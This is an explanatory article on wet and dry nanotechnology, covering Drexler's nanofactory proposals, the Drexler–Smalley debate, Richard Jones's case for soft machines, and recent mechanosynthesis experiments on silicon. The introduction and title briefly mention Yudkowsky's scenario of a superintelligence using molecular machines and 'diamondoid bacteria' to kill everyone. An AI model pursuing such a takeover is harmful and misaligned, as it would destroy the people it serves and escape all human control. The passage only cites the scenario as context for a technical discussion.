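# Wet and dry nanotechnology, and their place in AI takeover scenarios

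## What separates wet from dry nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the making and use of structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres across. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, or the width of a few atoms. Most products sold as nanotechnology, such as sun creams with very fine particles, have no moving parts. Wet and dry nanotechnology are two versions of a more ambitious idea, which is to make working machines the size of molecules, including some that can build other things.

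Wet nanotechnology means molecular machines made of soft parts that assemble and work in water, like those in every living cell. Dry nanotechnology, proposed by the engineer K. Eric Drexler, means stiff machines, made of diamond or something like it, that would work in a sealed vacuum and build by moving molecules into place. Engineers already modify the machines in cells, but nobody has built the dry kind, and chemists and physicists have argued for decades over whether anyone could. The argument has since spread to AI safety, because the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has described a superintelligence (an AI far better than humans at nearly all thinking tasks) that uses wet machines to make dry ones and then kills everyone.

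Some scientists use "wet" and "dry" more loosely. Reason's *Small Wonders* (2002) reported a speech by the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley on the "wet side" and the "dry side" of nanotechnology. His wet side was close to ordinary biotechnology, and his dry side included the electronics and mechanics of metals and ceramics. A carbon nanotube transistor is dry in that sense but has little to do with Drexler's proposal.

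### Two machines

The ribosome is the machine that makes proteins in every cell. A protein starts as a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds. Their order largely determines the shape the chain folds into. A strand of RNA encodes that order, using three letters for each amino acid. The ribosome clamps onto the strand, and amino acids drift through the water around it, each attached to a small carrier molecule. Most carriers that bump into the ribosome drift off again. When a carrier's letters match the next three on the strand, it sticks, the ribosome holds its amino acid against the end of the growing chain, and a bond forms. The strand then shifts by three letters. In bacteria, this happens about fifteen to twenty times a second.

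Ribosomes also come together without a builder. A bacterial ribosome consists of about 55 protein molecules and several of RNA. A National Academies review of American nanotechnology research notes that, under the right conditions, these will form a ribosome in a test tube. In this process, called self-assembly, the parts move randomly and stick selectively until they are in place. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), the popular book that launched the dry proposal, compares it to shaking a box of car parts and finding a car inside.

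Drexler's nanofactory would work much more like a car plant. In letters introduced by Baum (2003) in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Drexler said it would contain computers for control, conveyors for transport, and positioning devices of various sizes, but no enzymes or living cells. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) summarises the detailed design, which dates from 1992. Small organic molecules arrive dissolved in a liquid, and devices at the entrance sort them and turn them all the same way round. Mills then use belts and rollers to press the molecules together into blocks up to a thousandth of a millimetre in size, and mechanical arms join the blocks into larger and larger pieces. After ten stages, a system weighing about a kilogram would deliver a product of about the same weight, some 20 centimetres across, in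 roughly an hour.

Drexler distinguishes solution-phase chemistry, in which dissolved molecules meet by random motion, from machine-phase chemistry, in which a mechanism carries the reacting molecules to each other and holds them in place. Using a mechanism this way to make bonds at chosen sites is called mechanosynthesis.

### Heat, stickiness and bonds

Heat keeps every small object in constant random motion, called Brownian motion. At room temperature, the energy of this motion is about 2.5 kilojoules per mole (kJ/mol), where a mole is 6 × 10²³ molecules. This energy determines which bonds hold and which break, and therefore what a molecular machine can do.

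At room temperature, thermal energy (*RT*) is about 2.5 kJ/mol. Breaking a covalent bond, in which two atoms share electrons, takes far more: about 350 kJ/mol for two carbon atoms, or 140 times thermal energy. Weak bonds are much closer to thermal energy. A hydrogen bond, the attraction between a slightly positive hydrogen atom and a slightly negative atom nearby, takes roughly 10 to 30 kJ/mol to break, and contact between two neutral atoms adds perhaps 1 or 2. The chance that a random jolt supplies an energy *E* falls off as e^(−*E*/*RT*). That chance is about 1 in 3,000 for a weak bond of 20 kJ/mol and about 1 in 10⁶¹ for the carbon bond, so even with trillions of jolts a second, the carbon bond would be expected to last far longer than the current age of the universe.

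Covalent bonds hold diamond together in every direction. A protein has covalent bonds along its chain, but its folded shape depends in large part on weak bonds. A typical protein is only slightly more stable folded than unfolded, by some 20 to 60 kJ/mol in total, or about the energy of a few hydrogen bonds. Cooking an egg therefore unfolds its proteins, which makes the egg set. For the same reason, proteins can flex and change shape with little energy, and many of them work by doing so.

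A cube shrunk to a millionth of its width has a million times more surface relative to its volume, so forces between surfaces come to outweigh weight and momentum. In *The future of nanotechnology*, published in Physics World, the physicist Richard Jones applied this to the tiny submarine of magazine illustrations. The submarine would stop as soon as its engine did, because water is as thick as treacle at that scale. Brownian motion would shake it and flex its working parts, and it would probably stick to the first surface it touched. Cells use the shaking to move parts about and the stickiness to join them, and Jones built a case against dry machines on this observation.

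### Why Drexler wanted to leave the water

Drexler's first reason was that proteins are poor engineering materials. He wrote in 1986 that protein machines "quit when dried, freeze when chilled, and cook when heated". He expected engineers to use protein machines to make tougher ones, just as people use hands of flesh to make tools of steel.

Heat makes a part held by a spring of stiffness *k*ₛ wander from its resting place by a typical distance σ = √(*k*_B*T*/*k*ₛ), where *k*_B*T* is the thermal energy for a single molecule, about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Drexler (2015), in *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks*, applied this formula to a machine that must choose among sites 1 nanometre apart. A stiffness of about 0.25 newtons per metre makes the spacing eight times σ, and heat then carries the tool to a wrong site less than once in 10¹⁴ tries.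 Drexler thought frames of protein or DNA could be that stiff. But the stiffness required grows with the inverse square of the spacing. Neighbouring atoms in diamond sit about 0.15 nanometres apart, and keeping the same ratio of spacing to σ at that distance takes about 11 newtons per metre, more than forty times as much. A machine that places single small molecules therefore needs much stiffer parts, or some other way of correcting its aim.

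Another difference is control over where a reaction happens. In Drexler's example from *Engines*, a chemist wants to replace just one of a hundred hydrogen atoms on the surface of a rounded molecule, the one "five up and three across from the bump on the front". Stirring in a reagent will seldom work, because the reagent encounters all the similar hydrogens equally. A machine that brings the reagent to one spot could target one hydrogen by position alone. Drexler told Smalley that keeping molecules away from everything they should not touch would also prevent most side reactions. Smalley answered that holding two molecules together gives far too little control over how they react.

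The third reason is speed. If an arm is a million times shorter and its tip moves at the same speed, it finishes each stroke in a millionth of the time. Drexler concluded that a factory of such parts would produce a million times more per kilogram of machinery. Open Philanthropy's notes of an interview with him, *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), give the example of a conveyor moving at 10 centimetres a second with parts 1 nanometre apart, which would feed 100 million reactions a second. The scaling is sound, but it assumes that friction and waste heat stay manageable. It is also an argument for small machines in general, including wet ones. In the passage of *Engines* that Freitas and Merkle reprint, Drexler pointed out that the fastest enzymes handle almost a million molecules a second, about the rate he assumed for his own mechanical arm.

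In wet nanotechnology, the solvent carries molecules everywhere without a conveyor and turns them through every possible orientation until one fits. A dry machine needs a mechanism for each of these jobs. Drexler acknowledged this in the interview and advised using solvents for as long as possible. He described a gradient from soft machines, which are difficult to design but fairly easy to make, to hard machines, which are simple to design but which nobody can make yet.

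### From roaming assemblers to factories

The central device of *Engines of Creation* was the molecular assembler, which would build structures by positioning reactive molecules. Drexler pictured a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long, about a million atoms in all, following instructions from a molecular tape. With more arms, a tape reader, chemical processors and a simple computer, it would become a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself. Drexler generously assumed that a replicator would contain a billion atoms and place a million a second, so it could copy itself in a thousand seconds. In a bottle of suitable chemicals, one replicator would become 68 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. The book also warned that replicators loose in the world might consume the living things in it, the "grey goo" scenario that made nanotechnology notorious.

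*Engines* tried to find the outer limit of what future machines might do. Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his doctoral thesis at MIT, had the narrower aim of showing that some such machines are possible in principle. It covers positional error, friction, radiation damage and the chemistry of diamond surfaces before describing a factory. Drexler still sketched a small assembler in 1992. Freitas and Merkle report that it would receive power and instructions through pressure waves and keep its interior clean with sacrificial surfaces that capture stray reactive molecules. But the main design was now a factory, and in 2003 Drexler told Smalley that it contained no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots".

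Much of the change was for engineering reasons. A free-floating assembler has to carry everything it needs to find materials, read instructions and copy itself. In a factory, each device can do one job on one kind of molecule, and Drexler told Open Philanthropy that efficient production would require this specialisation. The factory also weakened the fear of grey goo, since none of its devices can copy itself or gather its own materials from its surroundings. By the time of Jones's article, Drexler was saying that self-replicating machines were unnecessary. The plan still included copying, since a nanofactory that can make all its own components can make another nanofactory if someone supplies feedstock, power and instructions. On the 1992 figures, this would take about an hour.

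### Three questions in one pair of words

The terms "wet" and "dry" combine three distinctions: whether the machine works in water or in a vacuum, whether its material is soft or stiff, and whether its parts meet by random motion or because something positions them. The ribosome and the nanofactory are opposites on the first two and nearly opposite on the third. Other cases are wet in some of these respects and dry in others.

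| | Medium | Material | How parts meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribosome | Water | Soft | Random motion, then held in place |
| Bone, diatom shell | Water | Hard mineral with some protein | Random motion, steered by proteins |
| ATP synthase | Water and a fatty membrane | Soft | Random motion |
| Drexler's 2015 design | Solvent | Soft | A tool picks the site, random motion brings the part |
| Respirocyte (proposed) | Dry inside, blood outside | Stiff | Random motion outside, mechanism inside |
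| Nanofactory (proposed) | Vacuum | Stiff | Positioning |

Wet chemistry can make some hard materials. Bone is full of mineral nanocrystals set among protein fibres, and diatoms, which are single-celled algae, build glass shells from silica dissolved in the water around them. Abalone shell is 98 percent calcium carbonate, the main mineral in chalk, but the materials scientist Angela Belcher said at the conference Reason covered that it is 3,000 times stronger than chalk. Smalley observed, however, that life produces no steel or silicon crystals, and Drexler that no cell makes diamond fibre. Shells and bones also lack the gears and bearings that a dry machine would need.

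ATP synthase, the protein machine that makes ATP, the molecule most cells use as fuel, has something like a bearing. Hydrogen ions flowing through a membrane turn a ring of protein, which turns a shaft. The shaft forces a fixed head to change shape, and these changes join the two pieces of ATP, making three molecules per full turn. The raw materials arrive by drifting in. ATP synthase is a rotary engine built from flexible parts, so rotating machinery does not require diamond.

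Drexler's 2015 design falls between wet and dry on the third question. It is a kind of 3D printer, 50 to 100 nanometres across, that works in solution. Its tool moves to a chosen spot on the workpiece and makes that spot reactive. Building blocks of one type then wash in, drift about and bind only where the tool has been, so the tool never picks up a block. The cycle then repeats with another type of block. Drexler meant such printers as an early step towards dry factories. Open Philanthropy found that Jones was sceptical that soft machines could build hard ones.

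The respirocyte is Robert Freitas's design for an artificial red blood cell, a stiff sphere that would hold oxygen and carbon dioxide under pressure. It was discussed in 2004 on the blog of Jones, who had written that he would not rule out dry machines in an ultra-high vacuum a few degrees above absolute zero, but cared more about what works in water at room temperature. A reader named Hal replied that a device could be dry inside and still work in the body. Jones thought proteins from the blood would coat the device's surface, clog its valves and provoke the body's defences. Hal answered that only oxygen, carbon dioxide and glucose need to get in, and all are far smaller than proteins, so a soft outer coating might keep everything else away. Both points seem fair, but no one has built a respirocyte to test them. Sealing out water protects the mechanism inside, but any dry machine that interacts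 with living things still needs a surface that can withstand contact with them.

### Two meanings of "diamondoid"

Chemists use the word "diamondoids" for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons. The smallest, adamantane, has ten carbon atoms arranged as in diamond and sixteen hydrogens around the outside. It occurs in petroleum, and chemists make it by ordinary solution-phase methods.

Advocates of dry nanotechnology use "diamondoid" much more broadly. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, from a research network that Freitas and Ralph Merkle started, applies the word to any stiff covalent solid that has diamond-like properties and a dense three-dimensional network of bonds. Examples include diamond, carbon nanotubes, silicon carbide and even sapphire. Yudkowsky's phrase for his imagined weapon, "diamondoid bacteria", uses this broader sense. The existence of adamantane,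 a diamondoid in the narrower sense, is therefore no evidence that anyone can make a diamondoid gear.

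## Can positioning molecules replace an enzyme? Drexler, Smalley and the experiments

Drexler's nanofactory depends on machine-phase chemistry. The factory's tools would have to repeatedly make the right bond in the right place, without the enzymes and water that cells use. Smalley, who won his Nobel Prize for discovering the hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought no mechanical tool could do this. He and Drexler argued about it in print between 2001 and 2003, when neither had much experimental evidence. Some experimental evidence now exists, most of it published since December 2025.

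### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley began the dispute with *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001. He imagined an assembler whose arm picks up an atom and inserts it into a structure. Smalley argued that a chemical bond depends on the exact position and type of every atom nearby, so placing one atom means controlling its neighbours too. He supposed that each would need its own arm, and put the number of atoms involved at five to fifteen, all within about a nanometre. That many arms could not fit into the space, because they are also made of atoms. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that the atom would bond to the arm carrying it, and the arm would often be unable to release it in the right spot.

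Drexler and seven colleagues published a rebuttal the same year, and in 2003 he sent Smalley an open letter. Drexler wrote that since 1981 he had proposed positioning reactive molecules, and that he had never proposed gripping individual atoms. Bonds hold the atoms of a molecule in place, and most of those bonds survive while one end of the molecule reacts, so no fingers are needed to hold each atom.

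Freitas and Merkle added that many reactions involve only two reactants, so a surface can hold one and a single tool the other. Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope, joining a carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom. Freitas and Merkle also pointed to the ribosome, which builds a protein to an exact atomic plan without holding every atom, then releases the protein.

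These replies resolve the fat fingers problem, but the sticky fingers problem only partly. Some tools can release what they carry, as the ribosome does. But a new tool still needs a bond that is strong enough to hold its cargo and breaks before the cargo's new bond to the workpiece does. No general principle settles whether a particular tool has such a bond.

### Smalley's dilemma

Drexler had written that assemblers, "like enzymes and ribosomes", need no fingers. In the letters that Baum introduced, Smalley took up the comparison and agreed that a device with an enzyme at the end of its arm could do precise chemistry. But he argued that it would need a supply of enzymes, a way to pick out and hold the right one, and a way to notice when one was damaged. It would also need water, so it could not make anything that is unstable in water. A dry device would need a chemistry as selective as an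 enzyme's that worked without any liquid, which Smalley said had "eluded us for centuries".

Smalley's premise about water was a little too strong. Since the 1980s, chemists have run some enzymes in organic solvents that contain almost no water. These reactions don't help much with silicon or steel, so the wet half of the dilemma mostly holds. The dry half is weaker than it looks, because industry already grows silicon and diamond from hot gases. Those processes don't control where each atom goes, and Drexler proposed to add that control.

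### How machine-phase chemistry is supposed to work

Machine-phase chemistry controls where a reaction happens by positioning the molecules, as in Drexler's example of the hundred hydrogens. Chemical groups fixed beside the reactants can do some of the work of a solvent or catalyst. Because the mechanism holds the reactants facing each other, they collide in a good orientation more than a trillion times a second, as fast as the molecules vibrate. For "suitably chosen reactants", Drexler expected each device to carry out a million reactions a second, as reliably as switches work in a computer.

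Transition-state theory, the standard account of reaction rates and the one Drexler relied on, shows how much work the words "suitably chosen" do. For two molecules already in position, the reaction rate is roughly

*k* = (*k*_B*T*/*h*) e^(−Δ*G*/*RT*)

where *h* is Planck's constant and Δ*G* is the energy barrier between the reactants and the product. At room temperature, the factor in front is about 6 × 10¹² per second. If a tool holds the reactants together for a time *t*, the chance that they fail to react is e^(−*kt*). Suppose that *t* is a millionth of a second and that the tool may fail once in 10¹² attempts. The barrier then has to be about 30 kJ/mol or less.

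Many reactions that chemists run at room temperature have barriers of 80 to 100 kJ/mol, which is too high for a fast tool. The tool must either carry something much more reactive or use force to push the reactants over the barrier. Anything that reactive will react with most of what it touches. If a wrong reaction is also possible at the site, its barrier has to be nearly 70 kJ/mol higher than the right one's to keep errors to one in 10¹². Drexler proposed keeping the wrong partners out of reach, which works for distant atoms but cannot work for those right beside the target.

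Smalley's last letter attacked this weak point, though without the arithmetic. He compared chemistry to love, which nobody can produce by pushing a boy and a girl together. He argued that a reaction follows a path through the positions of many atoms at once, and that an arm moving along a few axes cannot steer it. Drexler had said that when a reaction gives the wrong product, one can change the reactants, the position or the neighbouring groups, or choose a different target. Smalley replied that the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list", and that anything better would need an enzyme-like tool, which would need a liquid.

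By then Smalley had conceded that a robot arm pushing molecules together would cause a reaction, "but most of the time it won't be the reaction you want." An experiment can test this prediction about yields, but the letters could not settle it. They also could not settle how long the list of reactions would be, or whether anyone could carry them out in sequence to make a solid object. Drexler relied on calculation for all three.

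### The simulated diamond tools

Freitas, Merkle and a few colleagues did the calculations in detail. Their best-studied tool is a small cage of carbon and hydrogen, with the carbon arranged as in diamond and two corner atoms replaced by germanium or silicon. Those two atoms hold a pair of carbon atoms, which the tool is meant to leave on a diamond surface. Freitas also filed a patent, *Simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis, and its method of manufacture*, which describes simulations of placing the pair and of reloading the tool from acetylene gas.

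Mann, Peng, Freitas and Merkle simulated the placement in *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part II* (2004). Lowering the loaded tool onto the surface released about 3 electronvolts (eV), so the carbon pair bonded readily to the diamond. One eV is about 96 kJ/mol, or some 40 times thermal energy at room temperature. Pulling the tool away then took about 5 eV if the pair stayed behind, and less if the pair came up with the tool. When the team simulated the motion of the atoms, the sticky fingers problem appeared in this design by Smalley's opponents. The germanium tool failed to leave its carbon behind four times out of five, and the silicon tool failed every time.

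The calculations also showed that two loaded tools would fuse if their tips met, and that a tool would strip hydrogen from the side of its neighbour, so a factory would have to keep its tools well apart.

The results were much better two years later. *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III* covered a larger patch of diamond, and Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface* put the computing time at over 100,000 processor hours. The germanium tool now worked at temperatures up to 300 K (room temperature). The silicon tool was still uncontrollable at 300 K but worked at 80 K. A tin version released its carbon reliably but came out bent. The germanium tool could also place a second pair near the first and fit a third into the gap between them, provided its position in the most sensitive direction was never off by more than 0.03 nanometres,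 about a fifth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond.

The later result, in which the tool reliably takes the route that requires more energy, is possible. When something pulls on a chain of bonds, which bond breaks first depends on how the strain builds up, so the outcome need not be the one with the lowest energy. But the predicted success rate went from one in five to dependable when the simulation improved, so simulation alone was too unreliable a basis for a factory, and the reaction had to be tested by experiment.

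### Moriarty's attempt on diamond

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, came to the project as a critic. The Kurzweil Library's *How To Make a Nanodiamond* reported that he had posted objections to one of Freitas's two methods for making the tool, and that the two were discussing them in friendly correspondence. Moriarty then joined the Nanofactory Collaboration, and his group was the only one in it doing experiments.

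Moriarty's group gave up on diamond after about ten months because diamond surfaces are extremely hard to image. Apparently only one team had imaged the atoms of the relevant surface. Without images, an experimenter cannot choose a site or tell whether any carbon has landed on it. The group moved to silicon, which is far easier to image, and used a microscope tip to flip surface atoms between two stable positions by mechanical force. This showed control over covalently bonded atoms, but it did not add or remove any.

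The attempt provides little evidence about Smalley's objection, because nobody got far enough to find out whether the germanium tool would release its carbon. It is more informative about planning from theory, since researchers had spent years on calculations for a surface on which nobody could check the result. The Nanofactory Collaboration had hoped to be assembling complex structures with many tools in parallel by 2023 and to have nanofactories on sale by 2030. It now describes its goal in the past tense, although it points to a 2025 development plan for a first nanofactory.

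### Carbon on silicon

By the mid-2010s, mechanosynthesis had almost vanished from the journals, but much of the work had gone private. *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a post on Somewhereville, the blog of a scientist in the field, traces the work from Nanofactory Corporation, which he joined in 2008, to CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, which the Canadian Bank Note Company formed when it bought Nanofactory in 2017. An earlier post, *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), explains that the group had been filing patents instead of submitting articles. Freitas and Merkle co-authored the company's main experimental papers.

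The company's method inverts the scanning tunnelling microscope, which ordinarily moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and measures the tiny current that crosses the gap. The operator usually does not know how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, which makes controlled chemistry difficult. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) replaced the tip with a silicon chip whose end is flat and clean, and scattered tall molecules over the surface below it. The chip is the workpiece, and each molecule acts as a disposable, upward-pointing tip that images the chip and can also react with it.

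Each tool has about fifty atoms. Its body is an adamantane cage with one carbon swapped for germanium, so it is a diamondoid in the chemists' sense. Three legs fix it to the surface. The pair of carbon atoms on top is capped with iodine, which keeps the tool from reacting until the operator removes it with a voltage. This leaves a radical, a molecule with an unpaired electron that bonds to almost anything. The operator lines it up with the target, sets the voltage to zero and brings the chip closer, 0.05 nanometres further at each attempt, until the image changes. For removing a hydrogen atom, the calculated barrier is about 1.2 eV at a distance and falls to zero as the tool and target approach each other. The reaction can therefore happen even at 4 K, four degrees above absolute zero, where there is too little heat to overcome the original barrier.

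In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used the same tool to add carbon. They covered the silicon with hydrogen, removed two hydrogen atoms to expose a reactive site, and placed the carbon pair there. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) worked on bare silicon and also tried a tool with shorter legs and carbon in place of the germanium.

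| Operation | Surface | Temperature | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | Hydrogen-covered silicon | 4 K | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair | Hydrogen-covered silicon | 4 K | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | Hydrogen-covered silicon | 4 K | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | Hydrogen-covered silicon | 4 K | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
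| Extend the other pair | Hydrogen-covered silicon | 4 K | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair | Bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom, new tool | Bare silicon | 4 K and 77 K | 163 of 163 | Blue and colleagues |

Smalley was nearly right about bare silicon, where the tool deposited its carbon only 54 percent of the time and tore out a silicon atom in many of the other trials. Two changes, both of the kind Drexler had suggested in 2003, made the process more reliable without an enzyme or any liquid. Covering the neighbouring atoms with hydrogen raised the yield for placing carbon to 93 percent. A redesigned tool removed silicon 163 times in a row, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2 percent.

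The sticky fingers problem turned out to be solvable here too. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the carbon's bond to the tool was slightly stronger than its new bond to the silicon (5.20 eV against 5.14), which implies that the carbon should tend to stay on the tool. Yet it nearly always stayed on the chip. Their simulations suggest that the carbon then tips over and forms a second bond with the silicon, so the transfer as a whole releases energy. Bond energies alone predicted yields poorly, which is a reason to distrust both the pessimistic and the optimistic predictions for diamond.

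The results call for caution because the company identifies what it has made by comparing microscope images with simulated ones, wants to sell the technology, and keeps the underlying data private. But the images are repeatable across hundreds of trials, and the papers report failures as well as successes.

### What positioning has built so far

The largest carbon pattern is an "X" of nine pairs, or 18 atoms, on the silicon. The most complex structure is two four-carbon chains side by side. Making it takes four consecutive steps, and multiplying their success rates gives about a 70 percent chance that all four succeed. If each step succeeded 93 percent of the time, a sequence of a hundred steps would succeed about once in 1,400 attempts. The assembler Drexler described in 1986 would have had about a million atoms. Blue and colleagues did some simple error correction by picking up silicon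 atoms that had come loose in the wrong place, but a large structure would need either far higher success rates or much more correction of this kind.

The work is also slow. The operator takes a new image after each approach, which usually takes minutes, whereas Drexler expected a million operations a second. Automation should help. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have trained an AI system to manipulate single molecules, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026).

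Somewhereville lists only four reactions for the company so far: removing hydrogen, removing carbon, removing silicon and adding carbon pairs. Smalley doubted that dry surfaces and a vacuum could support enzyme-like chemistry "of arbitrary complexity", and these four reactions do not refute him on that point.

Building in three dimensions has barely begun. *Mechanosynthetic Build Sequences for Semiconductor Materials with Three Degree of Freedom Nanopositioners* (Turner, 2024), a student paper from Virginia Tech, noted that no scanning probe had yet made a three-dimensional structure with a repeating crystal pattern. The 2026 papers do not report one either. Their closest results are the four-carbon chains, where the second pair bonds to carbon already in place, and an L-shaped pit that Blue and colleagues dug by removing about ten silicon atoms. Nobody has positioned atoms to make a piece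 of diamond, a moving part or another tool.

Diamond may be an especially bad material to start with. Each carbon atom inside it bonds to four others, but carbon can also bond to three in a flat sheet, as in graphite. In Turner's simulations, carbon kept settling into flat sheets and rings of the wrong size, and a tool that could move along three axes but not tilt never produced a diamond lattice. Freitas and Merkle had earlier worked out 65 reaction sequences for building diamond and the tools to make it, but some of the crucial ones need several arms at once or an arm that can also rotate, and existing microscopes have neither. Smalley's objection that the arms can move in only a few directions therefore partly holds for diamond, though better arms might overcome the problem.

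Turner found silicon carbide, a hard compound of silicon and carbon, much easier to build in simulation. But he used a fast, approximate method that has already misled him once. After finishing a sequence of reactions for pure silicon, he discovered that chemists could not make one of the tools it required.

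## Richard Jones's case for soft machines

Jones's objections concern the machinery around a bond-making tool more than the chemistry at its tip. Even a tool that made the right bond every time would need an arm to carry it, bearings, a motor and a sealed box to work in. He set out his objections in a book, *Soft Machines* (2004), and then on a blog of the same name, where advocates of dry nanotechnology regularly came to argue.

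### What cells prove

Drexler argues from biology that molecular machines are possible, because cells are full of them. Evolution had to build these machines from protein and similar soft materials, so engineers who can use something like diamond should be able to build better ones.

Jones accepts Drexler's argument that cells are an existence proof for nanotechnology. In an interview excerpted in Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use?*, he called it one of Drexler's most original contributions. But he thinks it proves only that machines like those in cells are possible, because those machines work on a different principle from Drexler's gears and conveyor belts.

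He explained the difference at a debate in Nottingham in August 2005, whose transcript Scott, Jones and Moriarty (2005) published as *Nanotechnology*. A mine pump obeys Newton's law, in which force equals mass times acceleration. For a machine the size of a protein, in water, inertia hardly matters, and the force on it is roughly

*F* = *γv* + *ξ*

where *γ* is the friction coefficient, *v* the velocity and *ξ* a random force from the water molecules hitting it. A protein 6 nanometres across that gets a knock loses its momentum in about three trillionths of a second. By then it has coasted about a hundredth of a nanometre, a small fraction of an atom's width. It cannot have anything like a flywheel.

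Muscle was one of Jones's examples of a machine that exploits these conditions. It contracts because a protein called myosin pulls on filaments of another protein, actin. Myosin has a head that grips the filament and a lever that swings. When a molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, binds to the head, the head lets go of the filament. The head then splits the ATP, which cocks the lever, and drifts at random until it bumps into a site on the filament and sticks. It then releases one piece of the split ATP, and the lever swings by 5 to 10 nanometres, dragging the filament along. The other piece then drops out, and a new ATP molecule binds and restarts the cycle.

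Jones told the audience that the molecule changes shape because the surrounding water collides with it, not because the fuel pushes the lever like steam on a piston. The fuel alters which shape is most stable, so the random changes go mostly in one direction.

This only works if the molecule is soft. A myosin head has a stiffness of very roughly 0.002 newtons per metre, so bending it by 5 nanometres takes about six times the thermal energy *k*_B*T*. Random jolts supply that much often enough to be useful. A part with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, which is more like what Drexler needs, would take 30,000 times *k*_B*T* to bend as far, and heat would never supply it. Jones also put the efficiency of ATP synthase at more than 95 percent, and attributed this to the enzyme's use of the shaking and flexibility that a mechanical engineer would try to suppress.

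John Storrs Hall, then chief scientist at Nanorex, a company developing simulation software for molecular machines, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same enzyme. Cats and dogs have no wheels, he said, but ATP synthase has a rotor and a shaft, and bacteria have propellers. If evolution made rotary machines only at the nanoscale, that scale may suit mechanical engineering unusually well. This is a good argument about the shapes of machines, but the shaft in ATP synthase is still a flexible protein, and large animals may lack wheels simply because blood vessels can't cross a freely turning joint.

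Another critic objected that evolution never had the chance to produce machines that work without water. Jones replied that calling a design optimal makes sense only for a particular environment. I think this reply somewhat weakens his own case as well as Drexler's.

If the success of machines in water isn't evidence that dry machines would work in a vacuum, then the absence of dry machines from nature isn't evidence against them either.

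Jones prefers that engineers learn from cells, either by taking working parts out of living things and putting them into artificial devices or by copying their operating principles in synthetic materials. He told the Nottingham audience that a nanobot would look something like a bacterium.

### A dispute about engineering

In Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, Jones expected dry nanotechnology to be very much harder to build than its advocates thought, especially if it had to work at room temperature, though he does not say that dry machines break physical law. He called *Nanosystems* a carefully written book without obvious errors that would quickly invalidate it. But he objected that nanoscale science had moved on since 1992, and that many vital components were still "black boxes", with a stated function but no worked-out design.

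On Hall's view, dry machines would be harder to make but easier to predict. He answered the charge of difficulty by saying that people are not clever enough to design what goes on inside a cell, but they can design bearings and gears. A dry machine might also turn a billion times a second, so a computer could simulate a full cycle. Many motions in cells take milliseconds, far longer than simulations could then cover.

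The prediction depends on the accuracy of the simulation, though. Peter Feibelman, in the audience, said that the formulas such programs use for the forces between atoms were typically terrible. Hall largely agreed, and said he would not trust his life to his own until experiments had checked it. He also said that nobody had found a "showstopper", meaning knowledge that proved the project impossible, and Feibelman replied that there were "no showstarters" either.

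Later that year, Jones turned his doubts into research questions in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, on Soft Machines. He told a reader to think of the list as a referee's report on a $50 million proposal. He would reject it, but award $2 million for preliminary studies and ask the applicants to come back in two years.

### Surfaces that rearrange themselves

The first challenge is whether the parts would keep their shape. Designers of molecular gears used software based on the assumption that a structure is stable if every atom has the right number of bonds and no bond is too distorted. This assumption often fails at real surfaces, where atoms shift and bond to each other in new patterns, a process called reconstruction. Some small diamond clusters end up coated in graphite-like carbon. Molecular gears have a lot of surface for their size. In a diamond cube 2 nanometres wide,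 roughly a quarter of the atoms are on the outside. Many of the proposed parts also have strained bonds.

The best reply is to cap the surface with hydrogen, which gives the outer carbon atoms something to bond to. Philip Moriarty, a sceptic of the larger programme, said at Nottingham that hydrogen-capped diamond and silicon were "really good choices" because they do not reconstruct. Adamantane, a tiny piece of capped diamond, survives melting at about 270 °C. Capping therefore works for simple, compact shapes. Jones told a reader that he expected limits on other shapes, which would include gear teeth and thin shafts. Each part would need its own quantum-mechanical calculation, and preferably an experiment.

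### Why a steady arm is not enough

Thermal noise is the second challenge. The typical wobble of a part is again σ = √(*k*_B*T*/*k*ₛ), where *k*ₛ is its stiffness, and at 300 K, *k*_B*T* is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre therefore wobbles by about 0.02 nanometres. The bond between two carbon atoms in diamond is 0.154 nanometres long, so this arm can be positioned precisely enough to single out one atom. An arm with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre can't, because it wobbles by about 0.2 nanometres, which is more than the length of the bond.

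| Stiffness (N/m) | Wobble at 300 K (nm) | Likelihood of being one bond length off, relative to being on target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 1 in 3 trillion |
| 1 | 0.064 | 1 in 18 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 3 in 4 |

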